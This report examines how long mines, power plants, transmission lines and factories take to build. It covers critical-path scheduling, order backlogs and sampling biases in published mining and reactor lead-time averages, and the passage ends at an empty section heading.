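# How long it takes to build mines, power plants, grid equipment and factories, and how fast industry could expand

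## What a lead time measures

A lead time is the time between two stated events in a project. The first may be the discovery of an ore body, a decision to build, an order for a machine or the first pour of concrete, and the second may be delivery, first output or full output. Companies and governments use lead times to judge how soon new mines, power plants, grid equipment and factories can add to a country's output, and economists use them to estimate how fast industry as a whole could grow. If a firm, a state or an advanced AI system with ample money and skill decided today to double a country's output of copper, electricity or transformers, what would it have to wait for?

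### From site to full output

The first step is finding a site. A copper producer has to find an ore body and drill it until its size and grade are clear, while a power company or transformer maker mostly chooses among places that already have land, roads and a grid nearby. Brownfield projects, which expand or convert an existing site, skip much of this stage, unlike greenfield projects, which build on a new one. Next, the owner uses design work and studies to decide what to build and whether it would be profitable. The owner then needs permits, often from several levels of government, and finance. Lenders rarely commit most of the money while a permit could still be refused.

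Equipment orders follow. Pumps and steel beams may arrive in weeks, but *Consequence of Lead Time on Capital Project Outcomes* (Zabelle and Parsons, 2017) reports that waits of more than 24 months for major items such as transformers were not uncommon. Project managers call a component a long-lead item when they have to order it so far ahead that its delivery sets the schedule. After construction, crews commission the plant by powering up its systems and testing them. The ramp-up from first output to rated capacity follows, as operators clear faults and learn to run the plant.

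### One project, several clocks

SunZia, a wind farm of about 3,650 megawatts in New Mexico with a 550-mile direct-current power line to Arizona, shows how much a lead time depends on the chosen start and end. Its owner, Pattern Energy, announced full operation on 18 June 2026 in *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026). In the announcement, the chief executive says that the company did the job "on time and on budget", and a senator calls it "more than 18 years in the making". Both can be right, because the company started construction in September 2023, while the Miami Herald's *After nearly two decades, this massive New Mexico wind project* traces the idea to 2006. Another Miami Herald report dates the start of development to 2008.

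| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| First idea, 2006 | Full operation, June 2026 | about 20 years |
| Federal approval of the route, January 2015 | Full operation, June 2026 | a little over 11 years |
| Purchase by Pattern Energy, 2022 | Full operation, June 2026 | about 4 years |
| Start of construction, September 2023 | Full operation, June 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| Start of construction, September 2023 | Line under power, 2025 | roughly 2 years |

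Even "permit granted" has two possible dates for the SunZia power line. SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026) gives January 2015 for the federal decision to let the line cross public land. The US government's tracking page, Permitting Dashboard's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2021), gives 24 August 2023 for the end of federal review. In between, the project changed hands and the owner switched the design from alternating to direct current, which required new grid studies. The eight and a half years between the two dates therefore include permitting, redesign and a search for someone to build the line, and the dates alone don't show how much time each took.

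A lead time also depends on which event counts as the end. The line was energized in 2025, but SunZia Transmission was still testing it in the first quarter of 2026, and the wind farm did not reach full operation until June. A lead time that ends when the line was energized leaves out at least five months.

The relevant lead time depends on what the developer already has. A developer with an approved route and a signed design faces the wait of under three years. One with money but no approved route or design faces something closer to the longer wait, though perhaps not all of it, since a better-funded owner might have avoided some of the idle years.

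Published lead times start and end at different points. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) counts from discovery to production and finds an average of 14 years for operating mines. *Equipment Procurement Slip on the Rise*, by the consultancy IPA, counts procurement from the first major equipment order to the last major delivery, leaving out the time spent collecting bids. Neither choice is wrong, but the two figures can't be added together, and a mine counted from discovery can't be compared with a power plant counted from first concrete.

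### The critical path

Stages overlap, so adding up their durations overstates how long a project takes. The critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, determines the project's length, so only shortening that chain shortens the project.

A hypothetical plant needs a permit (12 months), a building (18 months, started only after the permit arrives) and a large transformer (30 months from order to delivery). This example ignores the time for installation and testing. An owner who finishes each step before starting the next waits 60 months. If the owner orders the transformer on the day the permit arrives, the building is constructed during the wait for delivery, and the plant is ready after 42 months. Ordering the transformer on the first day, before knowing whether the permit will be granted, cuts the total to 30 months. The table gives the total under each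 arrangement if one or two of the tasks take six months less.

| Improvement | One step at a time | Transformer ordered with permit in hand | Transformer ordered on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Permit six months faster | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Building six months faster | 54 | 42 | 30 |
| Transformer six months faster | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Permit and transformer both six months faster | 48 | 30 | 24 |

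When the steps are done one at a time, shortening any of them shortens the whole project by the same amount. If the transformer is ordered as soon as the permit is granted, construction has twelve months to spare, which schedulers call float, so building faster doesn't open the plant sooner. In the 30-month schedule, permitting and construction together take exactly as long as the transformer, so shortening only one of the three doesn't help. A government that halved its permit times would see no plant open sooner unless the transformer also came sooner.

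Shortening the critical path slightly can also make another chain of tasks the critical one. The textbook chapter *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* gives an example with nine site tasks whose durations add up to 56 units of time, though the job takes only 30. The longest task on the critical path is placing formwork and reinforcement for concrete, which takes 12 units. Cutting it to 7 would shorten the job by only 1 unit, because another chain, through trenches and sewer lines, already takes 29.

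James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed the method for the chemical company DuPont in the late 1950s. In their model, deliveries and the release of funds are jobs like any other, and every job has a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take however much is spent on it. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes their first full test, on a new $10 million chemical plant, where only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had missed three of those. The computer calculations showed that the company could finish two months early at no cost, and another two months early for 1 percent more in variable direct cost, by speeding up only the critical jobs. DuPont did not run the project on this schedule, so these are calculated savings, and Kelley and Walker concede that the first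 two months may only reflect padding in the original estimate.

Overlapping these steps is risky because an owner who orders a transformer on day one may not get a permit. Zabelle and Parsons add that long waits force owners to choose the size of their equipment before they know how much they need, so a data-centre company, for instance, buys too much as a precaution.

### Making a thing and waiting for it

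Most of the lead time on a 30-month transformer order may pass before work on the transformer begins. The process time is how long a supplier needs to make one unit once work starts, and the rest of the lead time is mostly waiting in a queue. For one piece of offshore oil equipment, Zabelle and Parsons report a quoted lead time of as long as 48 months, of which the item spent about 18 in production and less than three being worked on. (They use "process time" only for those three months and call the 18 "cycle time".) For critical data-centre equipment, they give an average lead time of 15 weeks, with two weeks in production. Some of the difference is deliberate, because suppliers quote long waits to keep their factories evenly loaded and to press customers into ordering early. Zabelle and Parsons advise on shortening lead times and don't explain how the examples were gathered, so the examples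 are better evidence that the gap exists than of its usual size.

A simple theorem connects the queue to the factory's output. For any system that things enter, wait in and leave, the average number inside equals the average arrival rate times the average time each spends there, or L = λW. John Little proved it in 1961, and Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a proof that takes three lines for a period that begins and ends with the system empty. Plot the number of open orders over a period of length T in which N orders arrive, and call the area under the curve A. Then the average backlog is L = A/T and the arrival rate is λ = N/T. The same area is also the total time that all the orders spent waiting, so the average wait is W = A/N, and L = λW follows. When orders come in as fast as the factory fills them, the arrival rate is also the factory's throughput,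 the amount it completes per year. Hence

waiting time = backlog / throughput,

where the order backlog is the work that customers have ordered and not yet received.

Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year, takes six months to make each one, and has 300 unfilled orders. A new customer waits three years, with two and a half in the queue and half a year in production. If the factory doubles its output to 200 a year, the wait falls to a year and a half, even though each transformer still takes six months to make. If it instead halves the production time but still finishes only 100 a year, the wait stays at three years because the factory fills orders no faster.

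Little also points out that the law holds regardless of the order in which customers are served. A firm or country can outbid others for an earlier place in the queue, but this moves other buyers back, so the average wait does not change as long as the factory's output stays the same. Buyers as a whole can shorten their wait only by paying for more factories. The law is exact only for past periods. Using backlog divided by throughput to forecast the wait for an order placed today assumes that the factory will keep its present pace, and a supplier that is expanding may well deliver sooner.

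### Time per project and capacity per year

Throughput matters as much for a whole industry as for one factory, and it differs from the time one project takes. If a country starts ten plants every year and each takes ten years, after the first decade it finishes ten every year, with a hundred under way. If it starts 20 percent more each year, the number it finishes will grow at the same rate after a ten-year delay. Annual completions then double in less than four years, even though each plant still takes ten years to build.

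A long lead time delays growth but does not limit its rate, provided the crews, steel and machines for the extra projects come from somewhere other than the new plants. If the new plants have to supply what is needed to build the next ones, a long lead time also slows the growth rate. Long lead times make growth expensive as well, because builders have to pay for many plants long before they earn anything. If an industry grows 20 percent a year and its projects take ten years, builders have to start about six plants for every one they finish (1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2). With two-year projects the ratio is 1.4.

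Short projects don't guarantee fast growth either, since a single crew that builds a plant in a year adds only one plant a year. Scarce labour can also lengthen individual projects. Kelley and Walker describe a case in which the ideal schedule required 27 mechanics but only eight were available. Fitting the work to eight mechanics made the critical path about 20 percent longer.

### Missing and unfinished projects

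Truncation is one of two statistical problems that affect almost any average of past lead times. It occurs when a sample includes only projects that began and finished within a fixed window, so long waits are missing. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure incubation periods during an outbreak. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an early estimate for COVID-19 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. The bias grows when the number of new cases is rising fast, as the number of new projects would be in an industrial boom.

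A project is censored if it is still unfinished when the data end, so that its full duration is unknown. Dropping censored projects ignores how long they have already lasted and makes the average too short. *How Long Do Buildings Live* (Krych, Dittrich and colleagues, 2026), a review of how long buildings stand before demolition, found that estimates were about 50 percent too low when they ignored buildings still standing.

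Each kind of evidence on lead times suits a different part of the problem. Records of completed mines, power plants and transmission lines cover the longest spans, from discovery or first application to output, and are the most affected by truncation. Data on individual factories and large buildings give dates for separate stages, which show where the time went. Manufacturers' order books contain the backlog and the throughput, which together give the length of the queue. Permitting records cover only one stage, which may not be on the critical path. Wartime and other crash programmes are the best guide to how far urgency and money can shorten a schedule. Growth models convert lead times into growth rates for an economy that has to build its own machines. Forecasts give dates and quantities for a rapid expansion that nobody has yet observed.

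## Records of mines from discovery to production

S&P Global, a financial data company, keeps a database of mining projects, from which its analyst Paul Manalo publishes an average lead time about once a year. The 14-year average in his July 2026 edition comes from 203 operating mines. The edition also covers 29 projects that have been through feasibility studies (the engineering and financial assessments that precede a decision to build) but have not opened. Their lead times average nearly 30 years, based on the owners' expected start dates or, where the owners gave none, Manalo's estimates. The average for all 232 is 16 years.

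A year earlier, Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, grouped mines by opening date. Those that opened in 2020–2024 had taken 17.8 years on average to go from discovery to production, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. If that comparison is sound, the industry could turn a discovery into a mine in about six years as recently as the 1990s, and a government or firm that needs mines quickly might hope to match that pace. The six-year figure would be a poor basis for planning, however, if it resulted from how Manalo chose the sample.

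### Where the years go

Manalo (2023), writing for S&P Global, found that 127 precious- and base-metal mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. The fastest took six years and the slowest 32. The table splits the average into stages, in years, using figures from *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), also written for S&P Global.

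| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Construction decision | Construction to start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Construction takes 2.3 years, about 15 percent of the total lead time. If it went twice as fast, the average mine would open only 14 months sooner. Even for nickel, where construction takes longest, it accounts for less than a quarter of the lead time.

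The 13.4 years before construction starts include a good deal of time when little happened. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia took 32 years, from discovery in 1986 to start-up in 2018 (Manalo 2024). Its owners did not complete the feasibility study until 2011, and then had trouble securing funds. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, from discovery in 1993 to opening in 2022. Twelve of those years came after the feasibility studies, while the project changed hands and its owners struggled to raise capital. Even a mine that gets its permit quickly can take years to open. Michigan issued a permit for the Eagle nickel and copper mine in 2007, just over a year after the feasibility studies ended, but the mine did not open until 2014.

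A well-funded owner would avoid some of these gaps. The stage averages include years of waiting for finance as well as years of work, so they don't show how quickly such an owner could finish exploration and studies. They are more useful for a deposit whose studies are complete. On average, its owner takes 1.5 years to reach a construction decision and another 2.3 years to build the mine, so production is just under four years away.

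Discovery-to-production times also leave out the search before discovery and the increase to full output after production starts. S&P dates a copper discovery from the first drilling programme that finds potentially profitable ore, so it doesn't count earlier exploration. *From Commodity Discovery to Production* (2016), a World Bank study in *Global Economic Prospects*, charts two copper mines, one in the United States and one in Mongolia, where exploration took four to five years. After production starts, mines often need around ten more years to reach their rated capacity, according to a report summarized by the trade publication The Assay. This figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than the S&P stages, but if it is roughly right, reaching full output takes far longer than construction.

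### Have mines become slower?

The July 2026 sample of operating mines includes only those discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025. Slower projects discovered before 1990 are excluded, so a mine in the sample that opened in 1999 can have taken at most nine years from discovery to opening, while one that opened in 2022 can have taken up to 32. This truncation alone can create a rising trend in lead times.

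In a sample of mines discovered since 1990, the average wait from discovery to opening can rise over time even if deposits take no longer to develop. Suppose that prospectors find the same number of deposits every year, and that the wait is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 30. The mines in the sample that open in 1999 were discovered between 1990 and 1998, so they waited 1 to 9 years, with an average of (1 + 9)/2 = 5 years. Those that open in 2022 waited 1 to 30 years, with an average of (1 + 30)/2 = 15.5 years, about three times as long.

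Applying this directly to the published rise would be unfair because the sampling rule differs between editions. The 1990 cut-off comes from the 2026 edition, while the threefold rise comes from the 2025 edition, which states no cut-off and includes Russian mines discovered in the late 1980s. The 2023 edition included discoveries from 1980 onward. The 2024 edition doesn't restate the rule, but it can't have used 1990 because it includes Bystrinskoye, which was discovered in 1986. The 2024 and 2025 editions therefore most likely used 1980. The table repeats the example with both cut-offs, averaging over all the mines that open in each period.

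| Mines that opened in | Average that Manalo reports (years) | Example, discoveries from 1980 | Example, discoveries from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | about 6 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| 2005–2009 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 2020–2023 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

(The 1990s figure comes from the 2025 edition and the other two from the 2024 edition.) Truncation alone would produce the whole rise of about 12 years since the 1990s with a 1990 cut-off, and 7.5 years of it with a 1980 cut-off. The increase since 2005–2009 is harder to explain by truncation. Manalo reports a rise of 5.2 years, of which the 1980 cut-off would produce only about 1.5.

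The even spread of waits from 1 to 30 years is made up, and the result depends on it. If waits run from 6 to 32 years, as they did among the 127 mines, truncation accounts for about 2.5 of the 5.2 years. Waits for copper mines probably have a longer tail than that. In the records that the World Bank economists used, a third of copper discoveries since 1950 took 30 years or more to reach production, compared with 4.5 percent of gold discoveries. With a 1980 cut-off, a copper mine that opened in 2005–2009 after a 30-year wait could not appear in the sample, but one that opened in 2020 after the same wait could.

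A fall in discoveries would also raise the average. The rate of finding new copper deposits has halved over the last decade, according to MinEx Consulting's *Brownfield exploration gives copper supply breathing time* (2026). With fewer recent discoveries to develop, a larger share of new mines comes from old ones. If discoveries in the example halve from 2012 onward, the average for mines that open in 2022 rises from 15.5 to 17.5 years, again without any deposit taking longer. Over half of the 127 mines in the 2023 edition were gold mines, so a fall in copper discoveries would raise S&P's overall average by less.

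### Following discoveries forward

A better method is to group deposits by the decade of their discovery and include the undeveloped ones. *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017), a presentation from mining analyst Richard Schodde's firm, MinEx Consulting, does this for 4,676 significant discoveries since 1950, excluding bulk minerals. Companies had turned 2,120 of them, or 45 percent, into mines, an average of 12.4 years after discovery.

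Schodde calls the 12.4 years nominal, because only the quickest mines from recent discoveries have had time to open. To correct for this, he groups discoveries by decade and tracks the percentage in production by years since discovery. A deposit discovered in 2005 and still undeveloped in 2017 stays in the denominator as one that had not opened after 12 years, and he can compare it with deposits from the 1970s at the same age. On this basis, recent discoveries are turning into mines more slowly and less often, and the average delay is about 20 years.

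Part of the difference between 12.4 and 20 years comes from the correction for unfinished cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much slower mining has become. It is more certain that mining has slowed, because Schodde compares discoveries at the same age. *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025), from his firm MinEx Consulting, repeats the finding and gives a delay of 15 to 20 years, depending on the metal and place.

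The World Bank economists reach the opposite conclusion from the same firm's data. Tehmina Khan, Trang Nguyen, Franziska Ohnsorge and Schodde himself analysed 273 copper and 687 gold discoveries and write that average lead times have "fallen sharply in recent decades". They had no data on undeveloped deposits for their statistical model, and they acknowledge the resulting selection bias. If they measured the fall by sorting developed deposits by discovery date, the absence of deposits still awaiting development could have produced it. In the unchanging industry described earlier, with waits of 1 to 30 years and records that end in 2015, developed deposits discovered in 1980 average 15.5 years because even the longest waits have ended. Those discovered in 2005 average 5.5 years because the records include only waits of up to ten years. This bias makes the industry look faster, whereas sorting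 completed mines by opening date makes it look slower.

Lead times have probably lengthened somewhat, even after accounting for these problems. Schodde's comparison supports this, and in the 1980 example truncation doesn't explain almost four years of the 5.2-year increase since 2005–2009. Allowing for a longer tail of slow mines and the drop in discoveries would reduce the unexplained part, perhaps to a year or two. There is no good evidence for the tripling since the 1990s, because a truncated sample would give roughly the same six-year average even if the real average had been more than twice as long.

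Several of the usual explanations for why mines take longer to develop concern geology. IIMP's *Track 1*, a paper from a mining congress, cites deeper, lower-grade ore in difficult places. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) reports that the average depth of copper drilling has risen by almost 50 percent since 2010, to about 600 metres. But Schodde's earlier analysis of about 3,500 deposits for MinEx Consulting, *Key issues affecting the time delay between discovery and development* (2014), found that neither the size of a deposit nor the depth of rock covering it made a significant difference to the delay. Manalo attributes the rise in his 2024 figures to longer exploration, permitting and studies, and to a longer gap before construction, which he attributes to finance and construction permits.

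### What a high price can do

Money and urgency reach a mining company mainly through the price of its metal, so the effect of past price rises gives some idea of how much a determined buyer could speed things up. The World Bank economists estimate it with a duration model, which relates the wait to the characteristics of each deposit and country. For a wait of t years,

ln t = βx + z,

where x stands for the characteristics, β for their estimated effects and z for random variation. Because the model uses the logarithm of the wait, each characteristic multiplies the expected wait by a fixed factor. A factor of 1.2 means a wait 20 percent longer, and 0.9 means one 10 percent shorter.

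In most versions of the model, a copper deposit takes about 1.7 times as long to reach production as a comparable gold deposit. Public debt above 40 percent of GDP at the time of discovery is associated with a wait about 16 percent longer. For copper, rising prices at the time of discovery cut the wait by 10 to 15 percent. The economists estimate this reduction at two to three years in low-income countries since 2000. *From commodity discovery to production* (Shaukat Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), a working paper by the same four economists, reports the same range.

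The timing of the price rise matters, as later price changes, between discovery and production, made no clear difference. The economists suggest that companies obtain licences and negotiate rights around the time of discovery, and are reluctant to stop after spending heavily. The statistical evidence for the price effect is decent but not strong. The effect is significant at the 5 percent level in three versions of the model, but is not significant even at the 10 percent level in the fourth, which adds an index of government quality.

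Research on other metals also finds that prices matter. *A brief history of time* (Balde, 2020) applied duration models to 188 gold mines in 24 developing countries and found that rising prices at discovery and good ore led to earlier production. *From exploration to production* (Buarque Andrade, Frenzel and colleagues, 2024) followed 397 lithium projects through their development stages from 2004 to 2022. It found that the price of lithium carbonate was essential to whether projects advanced, while the number of years a project had already spent in development did not always matter. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume each mine will open a standard number of years after its discovery.

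Two to three years is a modest saving on a wait of about 20. An ordinary price upswing is also a weak test of how much high prices can shorten the wait, since companies know that prices may fall again before the mine opens. A buyer who guaranteed a high price for decades would remove that risk and might save more time, but these studies include no such case.

### Two averages for the United States

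S&P Global has published three very different averages for the time American mines take to go from discovery to production. Manalo's 2023 edition gives 13 years, ahead of Canada and Australia. Bonakdarpour and colleagues give almost 29 years in 2024, the second longest in the world after Zambia. In 2025 Manalo gives 19.1 years, against a worldwide average of 15.5.

The 13-year figure comes from only three mines, Pogo (opened in 2006), Ruby Hill (2007) and Eagle (2014), none of them on federal land. Bonakdarpour and colleagues argue that these are exceptions, and add ten American projects that have not opened. They use each project's projected start date, or assume 2030 if it has none. If the three operating mines average 13 years, the other ten must average about 34 to bring the overall average to 29, so most of the 29-year figure comes from mines that have not opened.

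Two of the ten, Resolution in Arizona (discovered in 1995) and Pebble in Alaska (discovered in 1990), did not have their permits when the study came out. A third, Lithium Nevada, is counted from 1978, more than a decade before the first commercial lithium-ion battery, when there was far less reason to mine lithium. The years since then are therefore a poor measure of how long a company that wanted the metal would have needed to develop the mine.

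The 2025 edition relies less on stalled projects. It adds only 20 unopened ones worldwide, all at the feasibility stage or beyond. The 2024 study added 141 to the original 127 mines, so more than half its sample had not opened. Manalo does not state how many American projects went into his 19.1-year figure, but this difference in samples most likely explains the gap between it and the 2024 study's 29 years.

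An average lead time needs to account for stalled projects, which are censored cases, but including them with guessed start dates creates other problems. Start dates slip. Resolution's owner has already moved the project's start from 2030 to the mid-2030s. IIMP's *Track 9*, another congress paper, cites research by Lagos and colleagues in which projects that ran over budget started production an average of 3.3 years late. Some projects will never open, so they will have no lead time to include in the average.

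A list of unfinished projects also overrepresents slow ones, because a deposit that takes 30 years to develop stays on the list ten times as long as one that takes three. In the example with waits spread evenly over 1 to 30 years, all deposits average 15.5 years, but those still waiting on any given day will average about 20 by the time they open. The July 2026 edition's figure of nearly 30 years has the same bias, so it does not show how long a deposit discovered today is likely to take. Manalo says this figure is five times the lead time of the 1990s, but that compares a group in which slow mines are overrepresented with one from which they are missing.

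The National Mining Association, an American industry group, supported the 2024 study and agreed its scope. S&P Global says the association provided no data or substantive input. *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*, a Reuters report in Mining Weekly, adds that the association paid for part of the work and was helping to lead a campaign to revive the US Bureau of Mines. The sponsorship is worth noting because the study's average is the longest of the three available and the only one backed by a lobby group. But the study states its assumptions openly and applies the 2030 rule to every country, so the sponsorship is no reason to reject its numbers.

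Comparisons between countries are shaky for the same reason. The 2024 study gives roughly 10 to 15 years for Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos, which suggests that poorer countries with lighter regulation build faster. But Schodde's 2014 analysis found that projects in countries with low political and economic risk were 30 to 40 percent quicker. In the simpler versions of the World Bank model, low- and middle-income countries are about a quarter to two-fifths slower. Schodde's 2025 presentation reports that gold and copper projects in Africa and Latin America were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to be developed as those in Australia, Canada or the United States. Rich countries may develop fewer of their deposits but be fairly quick with those they do develop, which would reconcile these findings. Including undeveloped projects in the average would then make rich countries look much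 slower.

### Expansions and fast starts

All these averages describe new mines. In the 2023 edition, Manalo left out some satellite deposits, which would use an existing mine's infrastructure. But from 2010 to 2024, MinEx Consulting reports, exploration at existing mines and at projects under study added four times as much copper to resources as greenfield discoveries did. Total copper resources grew by 946 million tonnes over that period, after subtracting the 296 million tonnes that companies mined.

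Expansions are quicker because the roads, power and ore-processing plant may already be there, and the owner knows the geology. Schodde found in 2014 that brownfield copper discoveries reached production sooner than greenfield ones, but the difference for gold was not significant. Copper companies have accordingly shifted their spending toward existing mine sites. In 2025 they put 43 percent of their exploration budgets into these sites and 25 percent into the search for new deposits, according to S&P Global. This produces more copper sooner but leaves fewer new deposits to develop later.

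A restart skips even more of the process, since the owner of a closed mine already has the ore body, the pit or shafts and usually a plant. Glencore suspended copper and cobalt production at its Katanga operation in the Democratic Republic of Congo after the copper price fell to a six-year low. Such capacity can return without a new discovery or a full set of studies, but the amount available is limited to what past closures have left.

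Some new mines have also opened much faster than average. The owners of Oyu Tolgoi in Mongolia, one of the world's largest copper deposits, began exploring in the early 2000s and had the mine operating in 2013, despite long negotiations with the government over finance. After major iron-ore discoveries in Sierra Leone in 2009, forecasters expected production in 2012, but work stoppages and a railway breakdown delayed the start. When the price of iron ore halved in 2014, one of the country's two foreign operators went bankrupt and the other halted production.

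Global Economic Prospects reports that conventional oil and gas discoveries can take 30 to 40 years to develop, whereas shale oil takes two to three. It attributes shale's shorter development time to better technology and low barriers to entry for small firms.

### Deposits that never become mines

An average lead time covers only deposits that companies have developed or that S&P expects them to develop. Schodde estimates that 50 to 70 percent of discoveries eventually become mines, depending on the metal. Large deposits and rich ores are more likely to reach production. The average therefore doesn't show how long a typical discovery will take to become a mine, or whether it will become one.

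Undeveloped deposits are also where a rapid expansion would have to start, and many are stuck for commercial reasons. MinEx Consulting found in 2025 that 52 percent of 250 copper and gold projects with studies under way or complete had stalled. Half of these stalled because they would have been unprofitable, and the other half because of environmental, social and governance problems, mainly opposition and environmental harm. Higher prices would revive some of the unprofitable projects but do little for the others.

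Few of Australia's critical-minerals projects are close to construction. Langford, citing figures from the accountancy firm PwC Australia, reports 907 such projects. Owners expect to make a final investment decision on just 13 of them within two to four years, and only six mining and similar early-stage projects reached that decision between 2022 and June 2026.

S&P Global's October 2026 review covers 263 copper deposits discovered worldwide since 1990 that each hold at least 500,000 tonnes of copper, and 165 of them have not produced anything yet. Companies have not completed feasibility studies for 135 of these. Of the other 30, 17 are probably the ones that S&P Global lists as in construction or preparing to produce. A buyer with unlimited money and every permit could start building at about 13 more deposits today and expect copper from them in two to three years, if construction took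 its usual time. The buyer would have to finish the feasibility studies before building at the remaining 135.

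## Records of power plants, transmission lines and grid connections

Most of a new mine's lead time passes before construction starts, but most records of power plants cover only construction, starting when the first concrete is poured. They are more exact than the mining records, but they leave out the years an owner spends obtaining a site, a design and a licence. In the United States, records of requests to connect to the grid cover part of that earlier period.

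### Reactors, counted from first concrete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of the world's nuclear reactors that includes their construction dates. In *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*, Hannah Ritchie used it to measure the time from first concrete to commercial operation for reactors that had opened by March 2023. The median was 6.3 years and the mean 7.5, because a few slow projects pull the mean up. One reactor in five took less than five years, and 83 percent took less than ten. The slowest, the second unit at Watts Bar in the United States, took 43 years, including a long pause after the government decided it didn't need the power.

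Japan built reactors fastest, averaging less than five years. South Korea and China averaged less than six, and India ten. These figures cover only construction, because Ritchie could not find planning times for a large sample of reactors. Planning would add an unknown number of years for a country that wants its first reactor. The sample also leaves out reactors that were abandoned before completion.

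Whether reactors take longer to build than they used to depends on how they are grouped. Ritchie groups them by the decade construction began and finds no clear slowdown. Reactors begun since 1990 took a median of 5.7 years, and none took more than 15. An older IAEA table groups reactors by the period in which they joined the grid and shows a steep slowdown. The world average rises from 60 months in the earliest period to 116 in the sixth, and the American average rises from 59 to 279, though the 279 figure is for a single reactor.

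Both ways of sorting reactors distort the trend, as they do for mines. Ritchie's sample leaves out reactors that were still unfinished in March 2023, so it could include one begun in 2015 only if it took less than about eight years to build. It omits France's Flamanville 3, begun at the end of 2007, and two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, begun in 2013. In the IAEA table, only 28 reactors joined the grid in the sixth period, compared with 151 in the fourth, so a few stalled projects probably account for much of the rise.

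The missing reactors affect the slowest build times more than the median. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) that most reactors now under construction were started within the last ten years. Of the older ones, only a prototype in India has been under continuous construction for more than a decade.

Averages for a single year are much less reliable. The seven reactors that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years to build, according to WISE International (2025), which campaigns against nuclear power. Only three joined the grid in 2025, and their construction times ranged from 5.2 years for Zhangzhou 2 in China to 13.6 years for Rajasthan 7 in India.

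### Solar, wind and other plants

| Plants | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors worldwide, opened by March 2023 | First concrete | Commercial operation | Median 6.3 years |
| Those begun since 1990 | First concrete | Commercial operation | Median 5.7 years |
| Seven reactors started up in 2024 | Start of construction | Grid connection | Mean 9.6 years |
| Solar farms in Australia | Design and approvals | End of commissioning | About 41 months |
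| Solar farms in Australia | Start of construction | End of commissioning | 21 months |
| SunZia wind farm, New Mexico | Start of construction | Full operation | 33 months |
| US plants of all types, completed in 2024 | Request to join the grid | Commercial operation | Median 55 months |

The Australian figures come from the Australian National University's *Renewable projects are getting built faster*. Australian solar projects took up to 83 months before 2011, and the total has since halved. All of the time saved was before construction. Construction and commissioning together have lengthened from 18 months to 21, which the researchers attribute to new regulations. This helps explain an apparent conflict with a global study described in pv magazine's *PV commissioning times up by 6 months over past 20 years* (2024). That study measures from the permit, so it would exclude any time saved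 on design and approvals.

The table has no construction times for gas, coal, hydro or batteries, and the evidence for them is less direct. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) describes a study of energy projects around the world, which took 40 percent longer to build than planned, a delay of about two years. This implies that they were planned to take roughly five years and took seven, so large, slow projects must make up much of the sample. Nuclear plants had the worst delays and cost more than twice their estimates on average. Hydroelectric plants went over budget by 36.7 percent and wind farms by 5.2 percent, while solar farms cost 2.2 percent less than budgeted. Cost overruns are only a rough guide to delays, but idle crews and repeated work add to both.

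Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, has given a much higher figure for nuclear delays, telling Power Technology that plants in most countries finish eight years late on average. This can't describe the typical reactor in the IAEA database, since the average one took 7.5 years in total, but it may be about right for recent projects in Europe and North America.

Plants that are quick to build also run late. Global Energy Monitor's *Wind and solar year in review 2024* found that, outside China and the G7 countries, only half the solar and wind capacity planned for 2024 started operating on time, and developers suspended another tenth.

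### Why a solar farm is quicker than a reactor

A solar farm uses thousands of identical factory-made panels, which crews can install in many places at once. A reactor needs large structures that crews build on site, many in a fixed order, with inspections along the way.

Suppose a solar farm has 100 blocks, each of which takes a crew two weeks. One crew needs 200 weeks, but ten crews need 20. A reactor whose critical path has 100 two-week tasks takes 200 weeks however many crews the owner hires. If one in ten of these blocks and tasks fails inspection and crews have to repeat it, the reactor opens 20 weeks late. With ten crews, the solar farm opens two weeks late if the faults fall evenly among them, and the finished blocks can start generating in the meantime if the grid connection is ready.

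Ritchie found no clear link between a reactor's capacity and its construction time, except perhaps for very small reactors, and no consistent difference between reactor types. Building the same design repeatedly seems to matter more. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's short construction times to building standardised designs in series, and the trade magazine ENR cites an analysis with the same explanation for France's faster construction in the past. Ritchie also cites research by Jessica Lovering and Jameson McBride in which costs fell with experience in France and South Korea, where designs were standard, but rose in most other countries. Construction times probably follow a similar pattern, though the research did not measure them.

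### What a fast Chinese reactor shows

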